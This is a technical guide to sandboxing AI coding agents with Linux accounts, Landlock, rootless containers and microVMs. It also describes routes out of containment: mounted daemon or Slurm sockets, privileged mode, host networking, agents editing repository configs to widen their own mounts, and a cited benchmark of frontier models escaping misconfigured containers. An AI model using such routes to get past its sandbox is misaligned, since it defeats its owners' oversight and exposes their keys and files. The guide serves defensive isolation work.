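Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process give up access. The process lists the folders and network ports it needs, and the kernel blocks access to everything else (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The restriction passes to every program the process starts, and nothing can lift it afterwards. Ordinary file permissions still apply, so Landlock can only restrict access further. Its network rules can limit ports but not destinations, so a command allowed to use port 443 can contact any secure website. It also can't yet restrict some operations, such as changing a file's permissions.

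Seccomp filters system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. A filter can block a type of request, such as attaching a disk. By itself, it can't block a program from opening a particular file, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name.

Bubblewrap runs a program with a view of the file system that contains only the folders the user chose. *Keeping secrets from Claude Code* now favors it over a separate account because it is faster and more flexible. A follow-up, *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access*, argues for wrapping the whole agent in bubblewrap from outside, because a bug in Claude Code could leave its built-in protections switched off.

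*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a tool for agents. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a container for each one causes a noticeable delay. Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that can be settled in advance, such as which folders the command may read. Other decisions, such as whether the command may contact a particular website, have to wait until it is running. For these, seccomp pauses the request and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks it and makes the connection itself, so the command can't swap in another address after the check.

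Sandlock can also give each step of a job different rights. In one example, a command reads a file in a private folder and pipes the text to a second command, which converts it to capitals. Only the first command can open the folder, so an attacker who took over the second would see the piped text but couldn't open anything else in the folder. Sandlock can also hold a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts or discards them, which gives local files an undo similar to the 48-hour one Railway offers in the cloud.

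Wang and Zheng measured the cost on a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory, using the database Redis for some of the tests:

| | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the rate with no sandbox |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
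| Small network message and reply, through the supervisor | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms (no supervisor) |

The start-up result is the most relevant to agents, and the difference is large. The Redis result is less informative, because a database that is already running rarely needs the supervisor. A build that wrote thousands of files through the temporary layer would need it constantly, but the paper includes no timings for such a build. Python, Node, make and pytest all worked once they had access to their temporary folders.

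Sandlock passed all ten of the paper's security checks, which tested whether it enforced its rules, not whether it could withstand a determined attacker. For hostile code on a machine that several customers share, the paper recommends a microVM. Sandlock won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12, but Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever protections the kernel supports, so other Landlock tools may protect less on an older kernel without the user noticing.

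Sandlock is meant for the developer's own account, but using it inside the agent's account seems better, because the agent then can't read alice's keys even if a Sandlock rule is too loose.

### Gaps, and what supporters reply

*A⁴U²* is too optimistic in saying that an agent with its own account "can only break its own home directory", even leaving aside kernel flaws that turn any user into root. *asb* uses the same method and has a long list of warnings, most of which arise because an ordinary account gets whatever the machine offers to all its users.

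One such thing is any file that everybody can read. Alice can list those in the likeliest places by searching as the agent:

```bash
sudo -u agent find /home /srv /opt -type f -readable 2>/dev/null
```

The agent can also see the commands other users are running, including any passwords typed in them. The sticky bit on `/tmp`, the shared temporary directory, stops the agent from deleting alice's files but not from reading those she left readable. Bubblewrap can give the agent an empty `/tmp` and its own process list.

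Programs that accept connections from the same machine are easy to overlook. Many developers run a test database without a password because nobody outside the machine can reach it, but an agent running on that machine can. The firewall rules above block these connections unless the program uses a socket file, which has its own file permissions. Without such rules, the agent can also connect to the internet and send out anything it can read. A filtering proxy can narrow that access, though how much depends on its list of permitted sites.

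When *asb* opens a project to an agent, the agent can read and write the whole folder, including password files and any access token in Git's settings. The usual solution is to move the real secrets out of the folder and give the agent test credentials, as Illuminated Computing does with its databases. An agent that works for several customers also needs a separate account for each, because everything that runs in one account can read every project opened to it.

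A less obvious problem is that if alice starts a test or build script that the agent has changed, it runs with her rights and can read her keys. *A⁴U²* has the agent install its own copies of tools because sharing them poses the same danger. Alice can largely avoid the problem by running everything in the project as the agent until she has reviewed it.

An agent with its own Linux user can't install system packages, but this matters less than it used to because Python, Node and Rust can install their packages in a user's own folders. A person can approve the occasional exception. Docker is harder to work around because it normally runs as root, and anyone in its user group can use it to control the whole machine. Illuminated Computing therefore won't add Claude to the group. The developer calls this the biggest annoyance, and plans to try rootless Docker or, if that fails, to give Claude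 a spare laptop.

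## The case for rootless containers

A rootless container lets an agent install system packages and safely run containers of its own, which a separate Linux account does not. The container looks like a whole machine to the agent, which can be root inside it even though the kernel treats the agent as an ordinary user outside. The agent can install a database or replace much of the operating system, and if it breaks something, its owner can delete the container and start another.

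*【Day 02】打造穩固基石* (ariel_c, 2026), a guide to hosting an agent that runs around the clock, chooses rootless containers because an attacker who breaks out gets only an ordinary user's rights. *devaipod* (cgwalters), a tool that runs coding agents in containers, is also meant to let the agent work with the project's own tools. Many projects already list these in a devcontainer file, a common format for describing a development environment. *Coding Agents For The Paranoid* distrusts the agent program itself, whose source code is closed. It also reports that the agent kept suggesting unnecessary packages, and reasons that the agent would sooner or later install a malicious one whose name resembled a legitimate package's.

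The first argument depends on which ordinary user starts the container. According to the manual for Podman, the best-known program for running rootless containers, the container's processes have by default the same privileges on the host as anything else that user starts. If a developer starts the container from a personal account, an agent that escapes gets access to everything in that account. Starting it from the agent's own account is much safer.

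### What a container is

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. Docker, the program that made containers popular, and Podman both build one from several kernel features and a set of files:

- Namespaces limit what the processes can see. They give the container its own list of processes, its own network interfaces and its own tree of files. Docker notes that the kernel has had this code since 2008.
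- Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources the processes can use. They don't protect data, but they can stop one container from bringing down the machine.
- An image supplies the files as a stack of read-only layers, for example Debian at the bottom, then Python, then the project's packages. The container sees them as one file tree and writes its changes to a separate layer on top. Several containers can share the same image, and deleting one removes only its own top layer.
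- Dropped capabilities weaken root. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as changing a file's owner or loading a driver into the kernel. Docker gives a container a short list of these and withholds the rest.
- A system-call filter, built with seccomp, blocks requests that containers rarely need.

In a conventional Docker container, root has the same user ID as root on the host, but with fewer capabilities and a different view of the filesystem. Docker can use a user namespace to map root to a different ID on the host, but this is off by default. Rootless containers require a user namespace.

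### How the rootless form works

According to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, a process can be root inside a user namespace and an unprivileged user outside it. Root's powers apply only to resources that belong to the namespace, such as the container's own network interfaces and the files of users whose IDs are mapped into it. Container root can install packages and create users, but it can't load a driver or override the permissions on the files of a user like alice, whose ID isn't mapped.

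Installing software usually requires more than one user ID, because a database or web server often runs as its own user. An ordinary user can map only their own ID into a namespace without the administrator's help. The administrator therefore assigns each user a range of spare IDs, called subordinate IDs, listing user IDs in `/etc/subuid` and group IDs in `/etc/subgid`.

Two small helper programs, `newuidmap` and `newgidmap`, connect these numbers to the ones inside the container without giving Podman itself any privileges. The helpers have a privilege that the user lacks, so they check each request first. Arch Linux's *NEWUIDMAP(1)* says that `newuidmap` confirms that the caller owns the process and that `/etc/subuid` allows every number in the request.

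Networking needs a substitute too, because an ordinary user can't attach a new interface to the host's network. Podman runs a program called pasta under the user's account. Pasta receives the container's traffic and opens ordinary connections on the host to carry it. *On Podman 6 and weeding out legacy* (Locati, 2026) reports that Podman 6.0, released in June 2026, removed an older program that did the same job.

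With this design, the container's connections leave the host under the agent's user number, so firewall rules for that number still apply. But the one-hop limit on AWS's metadata service probably doesn't stop the container from using the service, because replies only have to reach pasta on the host, which then passes their contents into the container.

Podman stores images in the user's home directory instead of a system folder. Since Linux 5.12, an ordinary user can combine an image's layers with the kernel's overlay file system. Older kernels need a slower program to do this. Each account normally keeps its own copy of every image, because users can't easily share them.

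### Working out who owns a file

In this example, the account `agent` has user number 1001 and this line in `/etc/subuid`:

```text
agent:100000:65536
```

The range starts at 100000 and contains 65,536 numbers, so it ends at 165535. By default, Podman makes the account itself root in the container and assigns the subordinate numbers in order from 1:

- host(0) = 1001
- host(n) = 100000 + (n − 1), for n from 1 to 65,536

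Container user 1 is therefore host user 100000, and container user 1000 is 100000 + 999 = 100999. Walsh (2019), in *How does rootless Podman work?*, shows how to check this by printing `/proc/self/uid_map` inside the container. For this account it would contain:

```text
0     1001       1
1   100000   65536
```

Each line gives the first number inside, the first number outside and how many follow. If the agent mounts a host folder that everyone can write to, and three container users each create a file there with the usual permissions, the result is:

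| Who writes the file | Owner as seen on the host | Can the `agent` account edit it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Container root (0) | `agent` (1001) | Yes |
| Container user 1 | 100000, which has no name | No |
| Container user 1000 | 100999, which has no name | No |

The account can still fix the last two files by changing their owner. It can do this in a shell opened with `podman unshare`, where it is root over its whole range of user IDs.

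Files owned by users outside the mapping, such as alice, appear in the container as owned by "nobody". Container root has no more access to them than the `agent` account has outside, and may have less. In the earlier example, `agent` could write to `/srv/project` because the account belonged to the `project` group. Podman drops such extra groups unless the user adds `--group-add keep-groups`.

The most common problem with shared files occurs because many images run as an ordinary user instead of root. *Coding Agents For The Paranoid* describes an image with a user called `claude`, which couldn't write to a mounted file because root owned the file inside the container. The solution was to give `claude` user ID 1234 and start the container with `--userns=keep-id:uid=1234,gid=1234`. Podman then treated `claude` as the author's account on the host, so files written inside or outside the container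 had the same owner.

The author also mounted a single file rather than its folder. The text editor Neovim saved the file by replacing it, which left the host and the container with different versions. Mounting the folder avoids this.

Podman's manual and Red Hat's *rootless podman user namespace modes* describe the main choices, which work out as follows for this account:

| Mode | Container root on the host | Account 1001 inside the container |
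|---|---|---|
| Default | 1001 | Root |
| `keep-id` | 100000 | User 1001 |
| `keep-id:uid=1234` | 100000 | User 1234 |
| `nomap` | 100000 | Absent |
| `auto` | An unused number from the range | Absent |

`keep-id` fixes file ownership but adds little protection if the agent can become root inside the container, because root there can switch to any user in the mapping, including the account itself. `nomap` is stronger because an escaped process would run under a user ID that owns only container files, and it couldn't open the account's home directory if that directory is closed to other users. But the agent also can't write to a project folder that belongs to the account. One solution is to keep the code in a volume (storage that Podman manages) and exchange changes through Git, as devaipod already does to avoid ownership problems.

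### Giving a second agent its own numbers

A second agent with its own account, say number 1002, needs a range that starts where the first one ends:

```text
agent:100000:65536
agent2:165536:65536
```

The second account's user ID range runs from 165536 to 231071, so user 1000 in its containers is host user 166535. If both accounts had the first range, user 1000 in either agent's container would be host user 100999. The kernel would treat the two as the same user, so file permissions would not protect one agent's files if the other agent reached them. Podman's tutorial warns that overlapping ranges could let one user corrupt another's namespace.

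Walsh also warns about real accounts. If someone's account has the user ID 100001, the first agent can become that user. A small machine is unlikely to have such an account, but a company's login directory may assign IDs that high. Other container programs also use these ranges, including Apptainer, which is common on research clusters.

Two agents under the same account share one range of subordinate user IDs by default, so those IDs don't isolate the agents from each other. The `auto` mode gives each container a different part of the range, but every container in the account has to use it, because a single container in the default mode takes the whole range.

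Subordinate numbers also leave a gap in the limits on the account. A disk quota for user 1001 doesn't count files that belong to user 100999. A firewall rule for user 1001 covers traffic through pasta, but not a process that runs as 100999 directly on the host's network. A second rule closes the network gap:

```bash
sudo iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner 100000-165535 -j REJECT
```

The same rule is necessary in `ip6tables`.

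### Podman and Docker

Podman has no central service. According to codesmash.dev's *Why I Ditched Docker for Podman (And You Should Too)*, a container is a direct child of the command that started it and runs with the user's privileges.

In conventional Docker, the `docker` command sends requests to a permanent background service, the daemon, which runs as root. The requests go through a socket, a special file that programs use to communicate. Anyone who can use the socket can start a container with any host folder mounted, including the top-level one, and change its files without restriction. An agent with access to the socket therefore has root on the host without exploiting any flaw. Docker warns that its `docker` group "grants root-level privileges".

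Docker also describes protecting the `docker` group with a password, so that a developer's other programs don't have constant access to the socket. It warns against relying on this to contain untrusted code, which could alter a script the developer later runs with Docker access. For stronger isolation, it recommends a virtual machine or rootless mode.

Rootless Docker runs the daemon itself inside a user namespace, under the user's account. codesmash.dev overlooks this option when it says that Docker's daemon always has root privileges. The similar-sounding `userns-remap` setting gives containers different user IDs, but Docker says the daemon still runs as root, so access to its socket is just as dangerous with the setting enabled.

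| | Rootless Podman | Conventional Docker | Rootless Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central service | None needed | Runs as root | Runs as the user |
| Container root on the host, by default | The user | Root, with fewer capabilities | The user |
| What access to the socket gives | The user's account, if the socket is switched on | Root on the host | The user's account |

For an agent, choosing between Podman and rootless Docker matters much less than avoiding the option in the middle column. Rootless Docker suits a project whose scripts expect Docker's daemon, while Podman has no daemon to keep running.

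### Containers started inside containers

Agents often need containers, for example to start a database for a test suite or to build an image. The simplest arrangement is to run the agent directly in its own Linux account and let it use rootless Podman or Docker there. Its tests can then run as root inside a container without the agent having root on the host.

An agent that already runs in a container needs another way to start new containers. Some people mount the host container engine's socket in the agent's container, so that new containers start alongside it. This gives the agent control of the host account that runs the engine, because the agent can start a container that mounts any folder the account can open.

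The alternative is to run a second container program inside the first container, but the outer container's restrictions tend to block it. Docker's *Tips* says rootless Docker inside conventional Docker needs privileged mode, which turns off the system-call filter, the AppArmor security rules and the masks that hide sensitive kernel files. devaipod's setting for nested containers grants a narrower set of capabilities, but its example configuration also requests privileged mode for compatibility with the standard devcontainer tool. A developer who opens the same file with that tool therefore gets weaker protection.

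devaipod's own control program uses both privileged mode and the Podman socket to create the agents' containers. The agents get neither, which is a sensible division. But the control program then needs protection of its own, since anyone who took it over could do whatever the account can do. It requires a login token for this reason.

### Settings that undo the protection

Four common settings remove much of what a container provides:

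- Privileged mode (`--privileged`) restores the dropped capabilities and turns off the system-call filter. In conventional Docker it also gives container root access to the host's devices, including its disks. In a rootless container the agent still can't exceed the account's rights, but it can reach parts of the kernel that the filter would have blocked.
- Host networking (`--net=host`) removes the container's separate network. The agent can then reach the host's local services, including any test database without a password.
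- A mounted daemon socket lets the agent start new containers with weaker settings.
- A mounted home directory contains the keys and tokens that the container was meant to keep away from the agent. In the default mode, container root is the owner of those files, so their permissions don't help. If the agent can write there, it can also change startup scripts that run outside the container at the next login.

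LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* cites a benchmark in which frontier models escaped every time from containers with common misconfigurations, including exposed Docker sockets, privileged mode and writable host folders. The figure comes from the founder of a company that sells stronger isolation, but the result is unsurprising because these settings directly give the container access to the host.

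Host networking has become riskier in rootless Docker. Before version 29.5, it connected a container only to a network that the daemon kept separate from the host's. It now connects the container to the host's own network, according to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, so an old configuration can expose more after an upgrade. The same page suggests host networking as a way to fix slow connections, but warns that it weakens security.

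Project files can also introduce these settings. *agent-sandbox* (thomaspeklak, 2026) describes a tool called `ags` that runs Claude Code, Codex and other agents in rootless Podman. If the repository contains a configuration file for `ags`, the tool also mounts any folders listed there. An agent that can write to the repository might therefore give itself access to another folder in its next session, unless the owner reviews changes to that file. For unfamiliar repositories, `ags` has a lockdown mode that leaves out those folders, secrets and connections to the host, but keeps network access.

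Other sockets can be as important as Docker's. ExCL's *Claude Code and Codex*, a guide from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes how to run both agents in Apptainer containers that contain only the current repository and a separate home directory. It warns against mounting credential folders, including those for SSH, AWS and Google Cloud. A mounted cloud key works as well inside a container as outside. But the setup also mounts a socket that lets the agent submit jobs to Slurm, the cluster's scheduler. Slurm jobs normally run as the user on other machines, outside the container, so an agent might reach the user's real home directory by submitting a job.

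### What doesn't work, or needs setting up

By default, rootless containers can't use ports below 1024 on the host. A web server can use port 80 inside the container's own network, as *The shortcomings of rootless containers* explains, but it needs a higher port on the host, such as 8080. An administrator can lower the limit, though a test server rarely needs this change.

Home directories on network file systems are a bigger obstacle, especially at universities and large companies. According to Podman's list of known problems, NFS and GPFS servers don't support user namespaces, so when root in a container tries to create a file owned by another user, the server rejects the request. The usual solution is to store the containers on a local disk.

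Networking is slower in rootless containers because all traffic passes through an ordinary program instead of staying in the kernel. Docker rates most of its rootless network options "slow" but gives no figures. The slowdown may not matter for an agent that downloads packages and calls a model, but it could matter for a test that moves large amounts of data.

GPUs require extra configuration in rootless containers. A rootless container can't create device files, even in privileged mode, so the host has to provide the GPU's device files and the account needs permission to use them. Podman 6.0 added support for AMD GPUs, according to Linuxiac's *Podman 6.0 Lands with Breaking Changes, AMD GPUs Support*. For research clusters, *Rootless Containers for HPC* (Layton, 2026) describes podman-hpc, a tool that adds the configuration for GPUs and for programs that run across many machines.

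Resource limits can fail without the owner noticing. Rootless Docker ignores its memory, processor and process limits unless the machine uses systemd and the newer version of control groups. Even then, most machines let ordinary users limit only memory and the number of processes. To limit processor time as well, an administrator has to add this setting:

```ini
# /etc/systemd/system/user@.service.d/delegate.conf
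[Service]
Delegate=cpu cpuset io memory pids
```

The account-wide limits described earlier are a useful backup because they cover all the account's containers together. Both these limits and rootless Docker depend on the agent logging in properly. Docker's service often fails to start when somebody switches to the account with `sudo`, but works after a login over SSH. An agent that has to keep running after logout also needs lingering, which `loginctl enable-linger` turns on.

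Some systems restrict user namespaces because these namespaces expose more of the kernel to ordinary users. Ubuntu 24.04 and later blocks unprivileged programs from creating them unless an AppArmor profile allows it. People who install rootless Docker from its package can use the profile Ubuntu already includes, but those who use Docker's installation script have to add one.

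## The case for a virtual machine of its own

An agent in its own virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, so if it crashes or takes over that kernel, the damage should stay inside the VM. The agent can be root, load drivers and run Docker, and its owner can delete the whole machine afterwards. A container, even a rootless one, instead uses the same kernel that protects the owner's files.

A separate kernel helps even when nobody is attacking. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. One agent ran an ordinary text search over the entire file system, which triggered a kernel bug and crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine in a security exercise, but ran them in its own container and crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers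 inside VMs, so such a crash should stop one VM and not the physical server.

A VM also avoids the difficulty of running containers inside containers, which Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) gives as a reason for choosing one. The agent can have its own conventional Docker daemon in a VM, because root access there gives it control of only the VM.

Many developers recommend this kind of separation. Anthropic's documentation for agents that operate a desktop advises using a dedicated VM or container with minimal privileges. Fedora Magazine recommends a microVM (a VM with very few simulated devices) for everyday coding agents, and a full or cloud VM for software that might be dangerous. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) reports that platforms that host agents for many customers, such as Amazon's AgentCore and the sandbox provider E2B, now favour microVMs.

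### How the hardware keeps a guest apart

The physical machine and its operating system are the host, and the VM is the guest. The processor has a mode for each. In guest mode, most instructions, including the guest kernel's, run directly on the processor at full speed. When the guest does something that the host has to handle, such as using a disk, the processor switches to host mode.

On Linux, KVM, a part of the host's kernel, manages these switches. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, sets up the VM and simulates its devices. The best-known monitor is QEMU. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) contrasts it with Firecracker, a much smaller monitor that Amazon built for microVMs.

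The processor protects the host's memory by translating every address twice:

1. The guest kernel's tables translate a program's address into a guest-physical address, which looks like a real memory address from inside the VM.
2. A second set of tables, which only the host can change, translates that into an address in the machine's actual memory.

An agent that has taken over the guest kernel can rewrite the first set of page tables, but those tables can only produce guest-physical addresses. The second set maps those addresses only to memory that the host has given this VM. If an address has no entry in the second set, the processor switches to host mode instead of completing the access. The agent therefore has no address that leads to the host's SSH keys or another VM's data.

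Translating addresses twice takes time. If both sets of tables have four levels, the processor needs four memory reads to find each of the guest's four tables, one more to read it, and four to translate the final address. The total is 4 × (4 + 1) + 4 = 24 memory reads, compared with 4 without a VM. Processors avoid most of this work by caching recent translations, and hosts reduce it further by managing memory in 2 MB blocks instead of 4 KB ones.

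Devices need a different method. When an agent saves a file, the guest kernel works out which disk blocks to change and puts a request in a queue in the VM's memory. The monitor reads the request and writes the blocks to a disk image, which is usually an ordinary file on the host. The host never has to interpret the guest's folders or file names. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) chose this design in *Firecracker* over sharing the host's folders because file systems are large and complex, and giving the guest only disk blocks keeps it from reaching much of that code.

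### The interface left to attack

A program in an ordinary container can make system calls directly to the host kernel. Linux has about 340 of them, and Docker's default filter leaves roughly 300, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). A flaw in any permitted call could expose the host. In a VM, the same calls go to the guest kernel. To escape the VM, an attacker needs a flaw in KVM, the simulated devices or the processor.

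In 2020, the monitor QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and could simulate over 40 devices. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, written in a language that prevents many memory errors, and simulated little more than a disk, a network card, a serial port and a minimal keyboard. Both monitors also rely on KVM, which added about 120,000 lines. Although code size is a crude measure of security, an attacker has far fewer features to probe in Firecracker.

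Firecracker also comes with a wrapper called the jailer, which confines the monitor itself. As Agache and colleagues described it, a monitor inside the jailer could make only 24 kinds of system call and 30 device-control operations, so an attacker who took over the monitor would have little access to the host. The jailer is optional, so a sandbox built on Firecracker may lack this protection. For example, the first version of the agent sandbox described in *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) doesn't use it.

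A smaller interface can still have flaws, and VM escapes did occur in 2026. VMs on the same processor also share its caches, so an attacker running code in one VM can sometimes infer another's data from small timing differences. For public clouds, Agache and colleagues recommend precautions such as turning off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. They accept that users with less at stake may prefer to leave it on for speed.

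### Rented, local and micro

A rented cloud VM separates the agent from its owner's computer most completely, because none of the owner's files are on the machine unless someone copies them there. It is also the slowest option to start. jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021) compared the options for a puzzle website and found that a rented DigitalOcean machine took about a minute to start. That delay is a problem for an agent that needs a new machine for every test, but not for one that keeps the same machine for a week. The owner also has to check which cloud role the machine has, because the agent may be able to get that role's keys from the metadata service.

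A local VM runs on hardware the owner already has. metachris.dev's *Safe Yolo Mode* uses libvirt, the standard Linux software for managing VMs, and creates one from a ready-made Ubuntu image with a single command along these lines:

```bash
sudo virt-install --import --name project1 --vcpus 4 --memory 16384 \
  --os-variant ubuntu24.04 --cloud-init \
  --disk /var/lib/libvirt/images/project1-ubuntu.img
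```

This machine has 16 GB of memory and starts within a few seconds. It runs a complete operating system, so almost anything that works on an Ubuntu server works there.

Most of the delay in starting an ordinary VM comes from the operating system. In the tests by Agache and colleagues, even QEMU started a stripped-down kernel in a fraction of a second. Ubuntu's standard kernel took about 900 ms longer, partly because it waited for old devices that weren't there and loaded drivers it didn't need. MicroVMs start quickly because they avoid this extra work.

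Firecracker's most quoted figures, a start in under 125 ms and less than 5 MB of extra memory, come from that paper and are now historical. In the paper's tests, Firecracker's own memory overhead was about 3 MB, against 131 MB for QEMU. Browserbase still gives 125 ms and 5 MB, but explains that the memory figure covers only the host's bookkeeping, not memory used inside the VM.

Reported start times for current systems depend partly on what is timed. Ghosh puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. LogRocket measured the time to create a sandbox on several hosting services and got 717 ms for E2B and 1,852 ms for Vercel, both of which use Firecracker. Superagent's *10 AI Code Sandboxes Compared* lists 150 to 170 ms for E2B, based on one customer's case. It also warns that some providers time the start of a stored image, while others wait for the first command to finish.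 The time until the first command finishes is more useful to an agent's owner.

Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, so it can't run directly on macOS or Windows. Docker therefore wrote a new virtual machine monitor for Docker Sandboxes that uses the virtualization built into macOS, Windows and Linux. Each agent session gets its own microVM and Docker daemon. Docker says the sandboxes start fast, but doesn't give a time. It also says there is no trade-off, which is hard to accept without memory figures because each sandbox needs its own kernel and another copy of Docker.

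On Linux, Podman users can get a microVM without learning a new tool. A small monitor called libkrun works as a replacement for the part of Podman that starts containers:

```bash
podman run --runtime=krun --rm -it fedora:44 /bin/bash
```

The command starts an ordinary container image with its own kernel in hundreds of milliseconds. Fedora Magazine warns that the default memory is so small that the kernel may kill the agent, so the article's setup allocates 4 GB. The microVM also ignores the user specified in the image and starts as root, so a startup script has to switch to an ordinary user. Versions of libkrun before 1.8 had a bug that stopped the Enter key from working in coding agents.

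gVisor, from Google, provides a second kernel without a VM. The second kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry, written mostly in Go. As *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains, the Sentry intercepts a program's system calls and carries out most of them itself, and a companion process, the Gofer, handles files. The Sentry reimplements about 200 Linux calls and makes only about 70 kinds of call to the host, according to shayon.dev. An attacker would first have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host kernel that those 70 calls can reach.

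Because gVisor reimplements Linux, some programs don't work with it. Wang and Zheng give the example of build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. Intercepting each call also slows programs that read and write many small files, as software builds often do.

| Form | Start time | Memory overhead | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud VM | About a minute (DigitalOcean, 2021) | The customer pays for a fixed amount, used or not | Quick starts |
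| Local VM under libvirt | A few seconds | Often hundreds of MB | Quick, cheap copies for short jobs |
| Firecracker | Low hundreds of ms, or 0.7 to 1.9 s through a hosting service | A few MB for the monitor, plus the guest's kernel and cached files | GPUs, shared folders, direct use on Mac or Windows |
| libkrun under Podman | Hundreds of ms | The guest's own kernel and cached files | Some container settings, such as the image's user |
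| Docker Sandboxes | "Fast" | The guest's kernel and a private Docker daemon | Published figures for speed and memory |
| gVisor | Near a container's, with no guest kernel to boot | The Sentry and Gofer processes | A hardware boundary, some system calls, speed with many small files |

### Inside Vercel Sandbox

Hosting services usually combine a microVM with controls on the host. For example, Vercel, a web-hosting company, rents whole physical servers from Amazon and gives each sandbox its own Firecracker microVM (Vercel, 2026). A Linux container inside the microVM runs the customer's code, and a firewall runs on the host.

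Suppose an agent in the sandbox installs a package from a private registry:

1. The install command runs in the container, and its system calls go to the microVM's kernel.
2. That kernel sends the network traffic out of the microVM to the host.
3. The host's firewall checks the destination against the domains and address ranges the customer has allowed.
4. If the registry needs a password or token, the firewall can add it to the request, so the secret never enters the microVM.

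If the package is malicious and breaks out of the container, it reaches the guest kernel, but it still can't reach the firewall or steal the registry token, which isn't in the microVM. Vercel assumes that hostile code may be root in the container and control the guest kernel. It treats the container as a convenience for developers. In August 2026, it offered hackers up to $1 million for escapes but excluded those that got only as far as the guest.

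For people who build their own, the most useful part of this design is that the firewall runs on the host. The agent can then have root in its VM without being able to change its own network rules, as it could if the firewall ran inside the VM.

### Snapshots and disposable machines

A snapshot is a saved copy of a VM that its owner can return to later. It may cover only the disk, or also the memory and the processor's state, in which case programs continue from where they stopped. With libvirt, an owner can save the machine before a risky job and restore it afterwards:

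```bash
virsh shutdown project1
virsh snapshot-create-as project1 --name "before-experiment"
virsh start project1
# let the agent work
virsh snapshot-revert project1 --snapshotname "before-experiment"
```

Saving takes about 10 seconds, according to metachris.dev. The owner can also clone the stopped machine to give a second agent the same tools.

Hosting services use snapshots to start machines faster. A new microVM needs its own virtual processors, disk and network card. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that it can't simply share these with a running microVM the way a new process can share memory with its parent. A service can start one microVM, install the common software, save it and restore many copies. Snapshots also let a service pause an idle agent. DeepSeek saves a microVM's memory and execution state, ends the Firecracker process to free the host's memory, and restores the machine when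 the next request arrives. Resuming can be slower than starting afresh. In LogRocket's test, Vercel took 3,333 ms to resume a sandbox, nearly twice as long as it took to create one.

Restoring a snapshot undoes changes only inside the VM. It can't recall an email, restore a deleted cloud database or retrieve a key that the agent has sent elsewhere. A snapshot that includes memory may also contain passwords that programs were using at the time, and every copy will have them. DeepSeek found a similar risk when it let agents build test environments, because later agents could find the answers in leftover files. It now deletes leftover data before saving an environment and uses separate accounts for the agents that build environments and those that take the tests.

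Tracekit Box avoids most leftovers by starting a new microVM for each job. Changes to the operating system exist only in memory and disappear when the machine stops. The agent's changes to the project survive as a patch, a list of edits that the owner can apply to the original files.

Like any ordinary computer, a long-lived VM accumulates installed packages, login tokens, data from earlier tasks, and any malicious program that restarts after a reboot. If the agent saves an injected instruction in its notes, that instruction can also affect later jobs. The metachris.dev setup keeps sessions open so that the developer can check on the agent from a phone. It also includes instructions for adding the VM to a private network, where the agent may be able to reach the owner's other devices unless the network's rules prevent it.

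A good compromise is to keep the code in Git and replace the VM regularly. Amazon's Lambda service, which runs customers' code in Firecracker, kept each environment for at most 12 hours when Agache and colleagues described it. An agent whose job takes days can have a longer limit, but someone should set it in advance.

### Cost, patches and other objections

The main objection to giving an agent its own virtual machine is cost, much of which comes from memory. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one server, but only 800 microVMs. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek uses microVMs for different tasks, such as security work. Its agents need little processor time while they wait for the model, and about 90% of sandboxes use 5% or less of the processor capacity they request. Many can therefore share a server if it has enough memory.

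MicroVMs waste memory in two ways. The host and the guest may each keep a copy of the same file data, and a guest doesn't normally return memory it has finished using to the host. If an agent needs 6 GB for a two-minute build, its VM could therefore hold most of that memory for the rest of the day.

Engineers can recover much of this memory. DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40.2% by letting microVMs share one copy of read-only files, although peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. In Tide, the agent's software signals when it starts waiting for the model and when a tool has finished, so the host can identify which memory to take back. In Wu and colleagues' tests on six tasks with each of three coding agents, Tide used 34% to 45% less memory over time than an ordinary Firecracker setup, and the agents' own software ran 1% to 5% longer. Firecracker has also added a way to report free memory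 to the host, though *Firecracker v1.14.0* marks this as a preview that isn't ready for production.

The start-up delay that Wang and Zheng object to is a good reason not to start a VM for every command, but an agent can run thousands of commands in one VM. A developer with one or two agents may hardly notice the overhead if the computer has a few gigabytes to spare.

Each guest also has its own kernel and packages to patch, so ten long-lived VMs are ten systems to maintain. With disposable VMs, the operator only has to update a shared image and replace the VMs that use it. In one week, DeepSeek's microVMs used 53,590 task-specific disks but only two base images. The host and its virtual machine monitor need updates too. Firecracker, one such monitor, required a security fix in 2026, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-5747*.

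Shared folders can undo much of the isolation. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that a VM protects only the host files that nobody has mounted in it. According to the metachris.dev guide, Lima, a popular tool for running Linux VMs on Macs, shares the owner's home directory by default. An agent in such a VM can read the owner's SSH keys without escaping the VM. Sharing only the project folder is much safer, but running a script that the agent has changed is as risky as it is with a separate Linux user.

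Copying the project into the VM and reviewing the changes that come out avoids both problems. Git is enough for most people. Tracekit Box automates the process by leaving credential files out of the copy and checking each changed file before writing it back. It requires explicit consent for sensitive files.

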